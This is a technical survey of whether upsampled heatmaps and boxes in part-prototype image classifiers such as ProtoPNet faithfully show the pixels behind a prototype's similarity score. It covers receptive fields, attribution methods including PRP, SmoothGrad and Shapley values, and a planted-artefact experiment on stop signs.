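# Where a prototype looks: the faithfulness of heatmaps in part-prototype image classifiers

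## How a part-prototype network draws its heatmap

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores a picture by how closely its parts match stored parts of training pictures. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, the network might match the head to the head in one training photograph and the wing to the wing in another, then add up the matches to choose a species. These networks are attractive because the matches they show as an explanation are the same ones that make up the class score. Most methods for explaining image classifiers instead start from a finished network and estimate which pixels mattered to it.

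These networks match lists of numbers, but people want to see a picture, so a drawing procedure turns each match into a heatmap or a box laid over the photograph. The design guarantees that the match was used in the decision, but not that the highlighted pixels produced the match. Researchers have been arguing about whether they do.

The original model is ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested on two photo datasets that later work keeps using. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with annotations for 15 body parts, according to *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026). Stanford Cars covers 196 car models.

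### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, a neural network that passes small filters over an image in layer after layer. Each layer puts out a grid, and each position in the grid holds a feature vector, a list of numbers recording how strongly the various filters responded there. For a photograph of 224×224 pixels, ProtoPNet's last grid has 7 rows and 7 columns, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each of these 49 positions is a latent cell. Since 224 divided by 7 is 32, it is tempting to treat a latent cell as the summary of one 32×32 square of the photograph. (It is not, or not only: the vector can depend on pixels far outside that square.)

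A prototype is one more vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has 10 of them for each class, so 2,000 for the birds, and it learns them together with the filters. To compare a prototype with a latent cell, the network takes the distance d between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Only vectors that nearly coincide get high scores. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, 0.1 gives 2.4, 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2.

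Comparing one prototype with all 49 latent cells yields a 7×7 grid of scores, the similarity map. ProtoPNet keeps only the largest score in the map. For each class, a final layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and sums the results, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. Each weight starts at 1 if it connects a prototype to its own class and at −0.5 otherwise. A last stage of training then pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the network to classify a bird as one species because it doesn't resemble another. In their worked example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. The final layer weights both scores and adds them to the woodpecker total, along with the weighted scores of the class's other prototypes.

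During training, a prototype is a free vector that need not equal the vector of any real image. A step that Chen and colleagues call projection ties it to an image a person can look at. Projection searches every latent cell of every training image in the prototype's class and overwrites the prototype with the closest vector. This could in principle ruin the classifier's accuracy, but two extra terms in the training objective make that less likely. One pulls at least one latent cell of each image close to a prototype of the image's class, and the other pushes the image's cells away from the prototypes of other classes. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an image classified correctly by a sufficient margin keeps its class if projection moves the prototypes only a little.

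After projection, a prototype equals the vector of one latent cell in one training photograph. This identifies the photograph and a position in a 7×7 grid, but not which pixels correspond to the prototype. Chen and colleagues choose the patch of pixels on which the prototype "activates most strongly", and they use the drawing procedure to find it.

### From a 7×7 map to a box

The procedure goes like this:

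1. Run the photograph through the trained network and take the similarity map as it stands before the maximum.
2. Enlarge the map to 224×224 by interpolation and lay it over the photograph as a heatmap.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged values, and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above it.

ProtoPNet uses this procedure on the training photograph to show what the prototype is, and on the test photograph to show what matched it. Any error in the procedure can therefore affect both sides of the comparison.

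Interpolation places the 49 scores at the centres of the 32×32 squares and fills in the remaining pixels by blending the nearest scores. Suppose one interior cell scores 1, the other 48 score 0, and the blending is bilinear, so values change in a straight line from one centre to the next. The enlarged map is close to 1 at the centre of the high cell. It falls to 0.5 sixteen pixels to the side, to 0.25 sixteen pixels to the side and sixteen down, and to zero at 32 pixels. The single high score becomes a smooth hill 64 pixels across, covering 4,096 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels. The hill gets its shape from the interpolation rather than the bird, so any photograph with the same similarity map would get the same hill.

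The top 5 per cent of the image is about 2,509 pixels, and the threshold that keeps that many pixels on this hill is a height of roughly 0.13. The resulting box is 56 pixels on a side and looks like a reasonable patch containing a head or part of a wing.

If the map has a second cell with a score of 1, so that the two high cells are at row 2, column 2 and row 6, column 6, the same 2,509 pixels come from two hills. The threshold rises to about 0.33 and each hill contributes a smaller cap, but the rectangle has to contain both. It grows to about 170 pixels on a side and covers 58 per cent of the photograph, and most of the area inside it has low values on the heatmap.

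The two scores need not tie for this to happen. In the one-hill map the threshold was 0.13, so a distant second cell scoring a little more than that is enough to pass the threshold and stretch the box across the image. The classifier uses only the maximum, so the weaker cell contributes nothing to the decision. Real similarity maps do not have a flat floor of zeros, so the numbers differ, but the mechanism is the same. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the box can land on wildly inaccurate parts of the image when several of the top scores are close together.

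### Variants of the procedure

Papers differ in how they describe the enlargement and the cutoff. Chen and colleagues give the 95th percentile and, in their main text, describe the enlargement only as "upsampling". In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) describe cubic interpolation with a cut at the 95th percentile. Carmichael and colleagues describe a bicubic enlargement and a box around the top 5 per cent. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) use bilinear interpolation and the 90th percentile, which they attribute to Chen and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues give the 95th. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) keep the 95th percentile but enlarge a map of distances,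 inverted so that small distances have high values, instead of a map of log scores.

These choices affect both the heatmap and the box. Cubic interpolation gives a rounder hill with a faint dip around it. A cutoff at the 90th percentile keeps about 5,018 pixels, more than the entire single hill above, so the edges of the box depend on small differences among the low-scoring cells.

The main objection still applies to every variant. Each one carries a cell's score to the pixels at the same relative position in the photograph, in effect multiplying the cell's row and column by 32, without accounting for how the network computed that cell. Carmichael and colleagues point out that transposing the grid, so that rows become columns, is enough to break the assumption that these positions correspond. The swap would leave each prototype's maximum and the predicted class unchanged, but it would move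 the hot spot to the other side of the diagonal.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and draws its boxes a little differently. At each branching point, the model finds the latent cell nearest to that point's prototype, at distance d, and uses the similarity exp(−d) as the probability of going right. To draw the box, the model enlarges the similarity map with bicubic interpolation and shows a rectangle at the location of that nearest cell. Xu-Darme and colleagues report that it first sets every other cell in the map to zero.

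This prevents the stretched box. A single non-zero cell produces a single hill, so the drawing now shows only the cell that the tree used. Nauta and colleagues conclude that the visualised tree is a "faithful model explanation", since the latent patch it shows is the one that determines the routing. This is right for the latent patch, but the conclusion does not carry over to the rectangle of pixels, because ProtoTree still maps the cell to pixels by position alone.

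### Which models still use it

According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, the same problem can affect several well-known successors that reuse ProtoPNet's code: ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes across classes; ProtoPool, which learns the assignment of prototypes to classes; Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can bend to follow an object's pose; and TesNet, which reorganises the space of feature vectors. Few of the people extending ProtoPNet seem to have treated the drawing step as a research question, and Carmichael and colleagues found that the vast majority of the extensions do not discuss it.

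Some models of 2026 still use ProtoPNet's scoring rule. Lin and Wright keep the log score, the maximum and the original training losses in their new model. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) starts from the same formula, then turns to architectures with other measures of similarity. ProtoPNet itself also still serves as a baseline, for instance in *Keeping Parts Honest*, where Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) remark in passing that the displayed region need not reflect what the model uses.

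It is harder to establish whether the newest models still enlarge the similarity map. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares each latent cell with a fixed list of learned vectors and takes the maximum over the grid, much as ProtoPNet does. The paper shows many pictures but specifies neither an interpolation method nor a cutoff. It reports that the location of ProtoQuant's explanations shifts when the image is changed, and attributes this to the inaccuracy of current methods for visualising prototypes.

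*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed directions in the space of outputs as prototypes, rather than vectors from training images. It takes the one cell where a prototype's response peaks, rescales that cell's coordinates linearly to the size of the photograph, and shows the patch at that location. Carretero and colleagues call this patch "the exact evidence" behind the prototype's contribution. The method has no enlarged heatmap, and therefore no blob, percentile or stretched box, but it converts the cell's position to pixels by the same multiplication as before.

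### What the box invites a user to conclude

In the woodpecker example, Chen and colleagues describe the boxed region as "the image patch that the network considers to look like the corresponding prototype". A user who accepts that description will naturally believe that the pixels inside the box produced the score, and probably also that the pixels outside had no effect on it, so that one could repaint the background without losing the match. Sacha and colleagues say that users usually do read the box this way.

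The heatmap has a colour for each of 50,176 pixels, all interpolated from 49 numbers. To anyone who doesn't know about the interpolation, it looks as if the importance of every pixel was measured. Carmichael and colleagues single this out as misleading to non-experts.

Such beliefs matter when people use the pictures to check a model for bias, which is one of the main reasons for drawing them. Xu-Darme and colleagues give an example from a ProtoTree trained on birds. The usual drawing shows tree branches in both the test and training patches, which suggests that the model has learned to recognise birds by what they perch on. When they traced the same similarity score back through the network to the pixels, they found that the bird contributed too.

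## What a latent cell can see: nominal and effective receptive fields

The nominal receptive field of a latent cell is the set of input pixels that can affect its feature vector. Changing a pixel outside the field has no effect on the vector, whatever weights the network has learned, while changing one inside may have a large effect or hardly any. The size of the field follows from the layout of the layers, so one can calculate it without training the network. In most of the networks in this literature, the nominal receptive field is enormous.

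A trained network may use only part of a cell's nominal receptive field. The pixels that affect the cell appreciably form its effective receptive field, which has to be measured. Much of the dispute over upsampled heatmaps is about which of these two fields should count.

### Working out the size

In a convolutional layer, each output position depends on a small window of the grid below. The kernel size k is the width of the window, and the stride s is how far the window moves from one output position to the next. Pooling layers, which reduce each window to its maximum or average, have a kernel size and a stride too. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace the dependence backwards from a single cell of the last grid. If the cell depends on r neighbouring positions in a layer's output, then in that layer's input it depends on

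s × r + (k − s)

positions. The first of the r windows covers k positions, and each further window adds s more.

Chen and colleagues used VGG16 as one of their backbones, the ordinary convolutional networks that supply the feature vectors. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers with k = 3 and s = 1, in five groups, and a pooling layer with k = 2 and s = 2 after each group. (ProtoPNet adds two layers with 1×1 windows on top, which leave the field unchanged.) The calculation starts from one latent cell, so r = 1, and works backwards. The last pooling layer widens the field to 2, and the three convolutions before it widen it to 8. In the group before that, the field grows to 16 after the pooling layer and 22 after the convolutions. The remaining three groups give 44 and 50, 100 and 104, and finally 208 and 212. One latent cell can therefore depend on a square 212 pixels wide in a photograph that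 is 224 pixels wide.

Most of this width comes from the strides. A layer with a k×k window adds k − 1 pixels multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers, so a 3×3 convolution in VGG16's first group adds 2 pixels and one in the last group adds 32. With the same windows and a stride of 1 throughout, the network's field would be only 32 pixels wide. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) gives spatial pooling as the most likely reason that changing the background can alter a prototype's heatmap. Pooling could have this effect because its strides widen the field of each latent cell.

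Araujo and colleagues also give a formula for the field's position. In VGG16, the field of a cell in column u, counting from zero, runs from pixel 32u − 90 to pixel 32u + 121. Cells near the edge of the grid lose any part of the field that falls outside the photograph. The central cell keeps its full 212×212 square, which is 90 per cent of the photograph, while a corner cell keeps 122×122 pixels, or 30 per cent. The average over all 49 cells is 52.5 per cent, the same figure Carmichael and colleagues list for this network.

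In deeper networks, every cell's receptive field covers the whole photograph. Araujo and colleagues give its width as 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. Carmichael and colleagues found that most of the backbones in earlier part-prototype papers have a mean receptive field of 100 per cent of the image. These include ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, all of which Chen and colleagues used. Carmichael and colleagues name VGG19 as the lowest, at about 70 per cent, but by their own figures VGG16, which Chen and colleagues also used, is lower.

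### The argument against the box

These sizes support a simple argument against the usual reading of the box:

1. People take the box to show the pixels that the similarity score depends on.
2. The score depends on the receptive field of the best-matching latent cell.
3. That field is far larger than the box.
4. So people are not entitled to read the box that way.

The first step is the usual reading that Sacha and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, the single high cell gave a box 56 pixels on a side, or 3,136 pixels. The central cell of VGG16 can depend on 44,944 pixels, about 14 times as many. *This actually looks like that* (2024) raises the same objection and so adopts a backbone with a small receptive field. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet's code already computes the receptive field but never uses it.

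The arithmetic shows only that the score *can* depend on every pixel in the field, so "depends" in the second step is too strong. Each pixel has a route through the layers to the latent cell, but the weights along that route may be so small that the pixel has little effect. Carmichael and colleagues ask whether it is fair to say that only about 5 per cent of the input contributed, when each feature vector is a complex function of every pixel. It could be fair if changing the other 95 per cent barely changed the function's output.

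So ProtoPNet's design doesn't justify concluding that the pixels in the box produced the score, although the box might still be roughly right in practice.

### How a cell can point to the wrong place

Besides the field being large, the pixels that matter might lie in a different part of the image from the one the heatmap marks. Wolf and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a network with two convolutional layers that takes a 3×3-pixel image. Each layer surrounds its input with a border of zeros and uses a 3×3 window whose top-left weight is 1 and whose other weights are 0. Suppose the top-left pixel of the image is 1 and the rest are 0.

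1. The first layer has stride 1, so it centres a window on each of the nine positions. The only non-zero weight is at the top left, so each output copies the value one row up and one column to the left of its own position. The 1 moves from the top-left corner to the middle of the grid. Outputs in the first row and first column copy zeros from the border.
2. The second layer has stride 2, so it centres windows on the four corners of that grid only and produces a 2×2 output. The top-left, top-right and bottom-left windows copy zeros from the border. The bottom-right window copies the value one row up and one column to the left, which is the 1 in the middle.

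The result is a 2×2 grid with a 1 at the bottom right. Enlarged to the size of the image, it becomes a heatmap with its hot spot in the bottom-right corner, although the top-left pixel produced the entire response and the bottom-right pixel has no effect on any cell. (Wolf and colleagues use the example to show that these heatmaps break certain axioms for attribution.)

The bottom-right cell's nominal receptive field is the whole image. This is a correct upper limit, but it would not have revealed the error because it does not show which one pixel mattered.

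The heatmap can be further off in a bigger network. If all 13 convolutions in VGG16 had kernels like these, each would shift its input by one position, which corresponds to 8 or 16 image pixels in the later groups. The shifts would add up to 90 pixels. Every latent cell would then depend on a 32×32 square 90 pixels above and 90 pixels to the left of where the heatmap puts it, almost three cells away in each direction.

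The transposed grid that Carmichael and colleagues describe also puts the box in the wrong place. If the best match for a bird's head is in row 2, column 6, the box moves from the upper right of the photograph to the lower left. Transposing the grid, or reshuffling its 49 cells in any other way, would not change the scores or the training objective, so training does not directly favor a grid that lines up with the photograph.

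The transposition is the less realistic of the two examples because someone would have to insert it. An ordinary convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so if the bird moves 32 pixels to the right, the pattern in the grid moves one cell to the right, apart from border effects. Such a network can shift the whole pattern, as in the example from Wolf and colleagues, but it cannot swap rows and columns.

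Together, the examples and the receptive field sizes show that the correspondence between grid and photograph is not guaranteed. They do not show that it fails in the networks people actually train, or that it fails badly enough to mislead someone who relies on the box. A hand-built network cannot settle either question, because the kernels in the counterexample put all of their weight in one corner and trained kernels may be nothing like that.

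### The case for trusting the position

Chen and colleagues offer little defence of the step from the 7×7 grid to the photograph, though a better one is available. They write that the similarity map "preserves the spatial relation of the convolutional output", which is true but only relates one 7×7 grid to another.

In VGG16, the formula from Araujo and colleagues puts the centre of each receptive field at pixel 32u + 15.5, which is exactly the centre of the 32×32 square where interpolation places the score. With the figures they list for ResNet-50, the centres fall at pixels 2, 34, 66 and so on, so the heatmap sits about 13 pixels too far down and to the right. That is less than half a cell, and a viewer would probably not notice it.

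If most of the influence on a cell came from near the centre of its field, the heatmap would mark roughly the right place. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) give a reason to expect this in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They measure a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the cell's value with respect to the pixel, meaning how much the value changes when the pixel changes slightly. They define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels whose influence is not negligible.

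This is because a central pixel has more paths to the cell. In a one-dimensional network of four layers, each with k = 3, a stride of 1 and equal weights, the nominal field is 9 pixels wide, and 81 paths lead from those pixels to the cell. Nineteen start at the central pixel and only one starts at each end. In two dimensions the counts multiply, which gives 361 paths from the central pixel and one from each corner.

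As the number of layers n grows, the distribution of paths approaches a bell curve, the Gaussian, with a standard deviation of

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

In a stack of n convolutional layers with 3 × 3 kernels, stride 1 and equal weights, the standard deviation of the effective receptive field grows with the square root of n, whereas the width of the nominal field grows in proportion to n, so the share of the nominal field that has much influence shrinks as layers are added. With a hundred layers, the nominal field is 201 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only about 8 pixels, so roughly 95 per cent of the influence comes from the middle 33 pixels or so.

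This result depends on assumptions that a trained network may violate. Luo and colleagues assume equal weights, or random weights with the same variance in every layer. For nonlinear layers, they also assume that the gradients are independent of the weights. They therefore also measured trained networks, including a ResNet that segments street scenes and has a nominal field of 505×505 pixels. Its effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7 per cent of the nominal square.

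Carmichael and colleagues accept this part of the defence. In their own heatmaps, they weight each receptive field by a Gaussian because they hold that central pixels matter more. This is slightly at odds with their claim that nobody can verify an attribution within a receptive field. One can test such an attribution by changing the pixels and measuring the effect on the score.

### How far the influence spreads

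The defence works only if the peak is narrow as well as in the right place. A box 56 pixels wide is a fair summary of a bell curve 20 pixels wide, but a poor summary of one 200 pixels wide.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, provide the most relevant measurements. They ran the CUB-200-2011 test photographs at 224×224 pixels through networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ProtoPNet classifies the same birds at the same image size. For the central cell of the 7×7 grid, they averaged the features over all channels and computed the gradient of that average with respect to every pixel. They then discarded the negative values, averaged over the photographs and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian. The Gaussians' standard deviations are given below in pixels.

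| Backbone | Nominal width of field | Standard deviation, horizontal | Standard deviation, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 | 62 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 | 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 | 59 |

(The nominal widths differ from those of Araujo and colleagues because the two groups used different implementations of the same networks.)

The effective fields are much smaller than the nominal ones and bear little relation to them. ResNet-152 has the largest nominal field in the table but one of the smallest effective fields. Kim and colleagues point out that among these ResNets the effective field stops growing with depth, contrary to the square-root rule.

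But a standard deviation of 60 pixels is still wide. On the fitted curve for ResNet-50, a 56-pixel box around the peak contains about 14 per cent of the influence that falls within the photograph. The share is about 15 per cent for ResNet-152 and about 9 per cent for ResNet-34, although the Gaussian fits ResNet-34 less well. A circle holding half of the total influence for ResNet-50 would be about 150 pixels across. So the heatmap can peak in the right place while the box leaves out most of what affects the score.

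Its smooth shading is also misleading at the scale of individual pixels. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern within the bell curve, with large differences in influence even between adjacent pixels. They attribute it to layers with an odd kernel size and a stride of 2, whose overlapping windows cover some pixels more often than others.

*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), a study of networks with unusually large windows, includes ordinary ResNets for comparison. It reports that half of the contributions to the central cell of a trained ResNet-101 come from 3.2 per cent of the image, and 99 per cent from 22.4 per cent. These figures support the box less than they first appear to, because the images were 1,024 pixels wide. At that size, 3.2 per cent is a square 183 pixels on a side, which would cover two-thirds of one of ProtoPNet's photographs.

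The same measurements show that the defence of grid position as a fair guide depends on the architecture, so it has to be made for a specific backbone. In RepLKNet-31, which uses windows up to 31 positions wide, half of the contributions come from 43.2 per cent of the image and 99 per cent from 98.6 per cent. The defence is harder still to make for vision transformers, because their attention layers mix information from all over the image, as Tomczyk and colleagues note.

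This evidence makes it likely that the scores of trained part-prototype networks depend on pixels outside the box, but does not prove it. Kim and colleagues measured backbones without prototypes, and further training can change the spread. When they retrained ResNet-50 to recognise the 101 object categories of another dataset and measured it on photographs from that dataset, the standard deviations were slightly smaller, at 57 and 59 pixels.

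The averaging is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues note that the gradient from a single image is sparse and varies with the image, so they average over many. But a ProtoPNet user looks at one prototype's score on one photograph. That score might come almost entirely from the bird's beak, well inside the box, or it might depend heavily on a branch 100 pixels away, and the average curve could be the same in both cases. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which can differ from the effect of removing the branch. Finding out how much the score depends on pixels outside a particular box requires altering those pixels and measuring how the score changes in a trained part-prototype network.

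## Attributing the similarity score to pixels

The upsampled heatmap places each similarity score using only its position in the 7×7 grid, so it may highlight the wrong pixels. The easiest remedy is to keep the trained network and replace the heatmap with an attribution map, which gives each pixel a share of the score. Attribution methods do this either by tracing the score back through the layers or by changing pixels and measuring how the score changes.

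Researchers have tried three such methods on part-prototype networks. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the score backwards according to fixed sharing rules. SmoothGrad averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over noisy copies of the photograph. ProtoPFaith estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players. The methods define a pixel's share differently, so they can give different maps for the same network and photograph.

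### PRP: tracing the score backwards

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, built PRP on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining class scores. LRP calls the score "relevance" and hands it down one layer at a time. Suppose neuron i feeds neuron j. Write z_ij for the contribution of i to j, which is the activation of i times the connecting weight, and z_j for the sum of all the contributions to j. Neuron i then receives

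R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

from neuron j, and adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The shares at each neuron sum to 1, so the relevance that reaches the pixels adds up to the score at the top, apart from small losses to constants and bias terms.

LRP normally starts from a class score, whereas PRP starts from one prototype's similarity score. It then goes down as follows:

1. At the maximum, the winning latent cell receives the whole score and the other 48 cells receive nothing.
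2. At the similarity layer, PRP divides the cell's relevance among the 128 numbers in its feature vector, called channels. Each channel's share is proportional to 1/(d + ε), where d is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype in that channel. The channels that match best receive the most.
3. In the convolutional layers, PRP uses a version of the basic rule that counts only positive contributions.
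4. At the pixels, it measures each contribution from the pixel value that would have contributed least, within the range that pixels can take.

Suppose a cell has only three channels, whose squared differences from the prototype are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. The squared distance is 0.05, which gives a similarity score of 3.04 if ε is 0.0001. Dividing the score in proportion to the reciprocals of the squared differences, about 100, 50 and 50, gives the channels 1.52, 0.76 and 0.76. If the neuron behind the first channel had three inputs, contributing 3, 1 and −2, the basic rule would divide each contribution by their sum, 2, and multiply by 1.52, giving 2.28, 0.76 and −1.52. The positive-only rule would divide only the positive contributions by their sum, 4, giving 1.14, 0.38 and 0. Both sets add up to 1.52, but under the positive-only rule the third input receives 0 even though it lowered the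 neuron's value.

After projection, a prototype equals the winning cell in its own training photograph, so every difference there is zero and the rule for the similarity layer gives all 128 channels the same share. The channels that make the prototype distinctive therefore get no larger share than the others.

PRP starts from the maximum similarity score, so it explains the number that the classifier used. The usual heatmap also colours cells with lower scores. PRP can mark separate areas too, but it traces all of their relevance back from the highest-scoring cell. On one stop sign, for example, Gautam and colleagues found relevance both on a sticker and on the letters "ST".

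### The watermark and the yellow square

Gautam and colleagues wanted to know whether a user could spot a network that relies on an artefact, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but is unrelated to it. A well-known example occurs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, where between 15 and 20 per cent of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. Researchers had already found a classifier that recognised horses by this watermark.

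One of ProtoPNet's horse prototypes came from a picture of a horse galloping on grass, with a watermark in the lower left corner. The upsampled heatmap highlighted both the grass and the text in that corner, so a user could not tell which the network had matched. The PRP map assigned high relevance to parts of the text. On a test photograph, the upsampled heatmap spread across the image, while PRP again highlighted the watermark.

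This example illustrates well what a finer map can add, but the evidence for PRP's result is mostly the PRP map itself. The paper does not report erasing the watermark and checking whether the prototype's score fell. Its experiments with traffic signs are more convincing because Gautam and colleagues planted the artefact themselves. They pasted a yellow square resembling a sticky note onto stop signs in the training data and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. They then removed the prototypes whose upsampled heatmaps seemed to show the square and retrained the last layer, which weights the remaining prototypes.

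The table gives the accuracy on stop signs, first for test signs with the square and then for test signs without it.

| Training data | Original network | Suspect prototypes removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | 100% / 6.5% | 21.6% / 38.2% | 88.8% / 38.2% |
| Square on half of the stop signs | 100% / 94.6% | 100% / 93.0% | 100% / 94.5% |
| Square on 15% of the stop signs, labelled as speed limits | 1.0% / 96.0% | 6.5% / 96.0% | 2.5% / 95.6% |

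In the first row, removing two prototypes seems to work, since accuracy on signs with the square falls sharply, but retraining the last layer restores most of it. Retraining only changes the weights on the remaining prototypes, so they must also have carried information about the square. They could include prototypes of other classes, because the last layer connects every prototype to every class. In the second row, removing the two suspected prototypes has no effect on signs with the square. The third row simulates an attack in which someone mislabels the marked signs so that the network classifies them as speed limits. Removing the one prototype that appeared to show the square barely helps.

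So the artefact was spread over many prototypes, and the upsampled heatmaps revealed only a few of them. This conclusion rests on the accuracies, not on PRP, but the PRP maps are consistent with it. In the network from the second row, they mark the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes, though more weakly for three. Two of those three respond strongly even to random noise, so a mark on the square doesn't prove that a prototype has learned anything specific about the square.

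Because deleting prototypes failed, Gautam and colleagues proposed cleaning the training data. They treated the ten PRP maps of each photograph as ten views of it and used clustering algorithms to separate photographs with the square from those without. The best algorithm sorted every photograph correctly when half of the stop signs carried the square, and about 98 per cent when a fifth of the signs did.

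### SmoothGrad times input: averaging over noise

Gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, tend to give speckled maps in deep networks. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the photograph several times and averaging the gradients:

G(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∇s(x + g_n)

Here s is the similarity score, x is the photograph, N is the number of copies and each g_n is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. G(x) measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and multiplying it by the photograph, pixel by pixel, gives something more like each pixel's contribution to the score. If a score were 3a − 2b for two pixels a and b, both with the value 1, their contributions would be 3 and −2.

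Xu-Darme and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the score of the best-matching cell in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They used ten noisy copies of each image, with a noise level of a fifth of the pixel value range. They averaged over the three colour channels, took absolute values, blurred the map slightly and kept the top 2 per cent of pixels as the patch to show. Because they took absolute values, pixels that lowered the score look the same as pixels that raised it. On their hardware, one PRP map took about 1.4 times as long to compute as one SmoothGrad map.

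The noise smooths the heatmap and also keeps it from being blank on a prototype's own training photograph, where the distance is zero and the score is at its peak. The gradient at a peak is zero, so a plain gradient map would show nothing. The noisy copies lie around the peak, where the gradient is not zero, although gradients from opposite sides partly cancel.

PRP is more closely related to gradient times input than it appears. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that LRP's basic rule gives exactly the gradient times the input in networks made of linear layers, max pooling and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero). PRP differs because it uses a positive-only rule and special rules at the two ends.

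### Axioms for a faithful map

Wolf and colleagues start from axioms that any attribution method should satisfy, taken from earlier work on explaining neural networks. They call a method faithful if it satisfies all of them.

| Axiom | What it requires | Upsampled heatmap, according to Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The shares add up to the difference in output between two inputs | Breaks it |
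| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the output gets a share of zero | Breaks it |
| Sensitivity | If changing a pixel changes the output, its share is not zero | The percentile cutoff breaks it |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its shares | The logarithm breaks it |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same shares | No verdict |
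| Symmetry | Two pixels that can be swapped without changing the output get equal shares | No verdict |

Completeness fails because the score comes from a single cell, while the heatmap spreads values over the whole picture without making them sum to the score. In the earlier example, one interior cell with a score of 1 became a hill whose pixel values sum to 1,024. Rescaling the hill could correct its sum, but the other cells would still add heat to the picture without contributing to the score.

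This also breaks the dummy axiom, since pixels can receive heat from cells whose similarity is below the maximum. A clearer violation occurs in the hand-built network with two convolutions, where the hot spot landed on a pixel with no effect at all. The cutoff breaks sensitivity because it removes pixels below the 95th percentile from the patch, even if changing them would change the score.

Wolf and colleagues do not say whether the heatmaps satisfy implementation invariance. The heatmaps seem to violate it, because the transposed grid that Carmichael and colleagues describe moves the hot spot without changing any score.

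The complaint about linearity is weaker. ProtoPNet's class score is an exact weighted sum of the log scores, not of the distances, so the logarithm is a problem only if one attributes the distances to pixels and then adds those maps to make a class map. Attributing the log scores instead would satisfy the linearity axiom without changing the network.

The other attribution methods can also violate the axioms. Wolf and colleagues argue that gradients can break sensitivity because a ReLU passes no gradient when it is inactive. For example, if a score rises with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at a pixel value of 2 is zero, even though setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the score to zero. They also say that a version of LRP, the method behind PRP, breaks implementation invariance.

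### ProtoPFaith: Shapley values for pixels

Shapley values satisfy all six axioms. They treat the pixels as players in a game whose result is the network's output. Let P be the set of all pixels and f(S) the output when only the pixels in S keep their values and a fixed baseline value replaces the rest. The share of pixel i is

ψ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The weights make this the average gain from adding pixel i, over all the orders in which one could reveal the pixels.

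Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with only a, 2 with only b, and 6 with both. Pixel a adds 1 when revealed first and 4 when revealed after b, so its share is the average, 2.5. The same calculation gives b a share of 3.5. The two shares sum to 6, as completeness requires.

Computing the Shapley values exactly for a 224×224 photograph would mean going through 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁵ sets for each pixel, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation called Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP handles all sets of the same size together. It treats the choice of which pixels are present as random noise on the input, and passes the mean and variance of that noise through the network, layer by layer. The difference that pixel i makes to the expected output is its average gain for sets of that size. Averaging over the sizes gives the approximate Shapley value.

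Each type of layer needs a formula for how it changes a mean and a variance. Wolf and colleagues derived the missing formulas for the squared distance and for a ReLU capped at 1, which they place before the prototype layer. They also removed the logarithm, so that the classifier adds up weighted distances. ProtoPFaith reuses the trained weights, but it can't be applied to an ordinary ProtoPNet that has already been trained, because the network must be built and trained with these changes.

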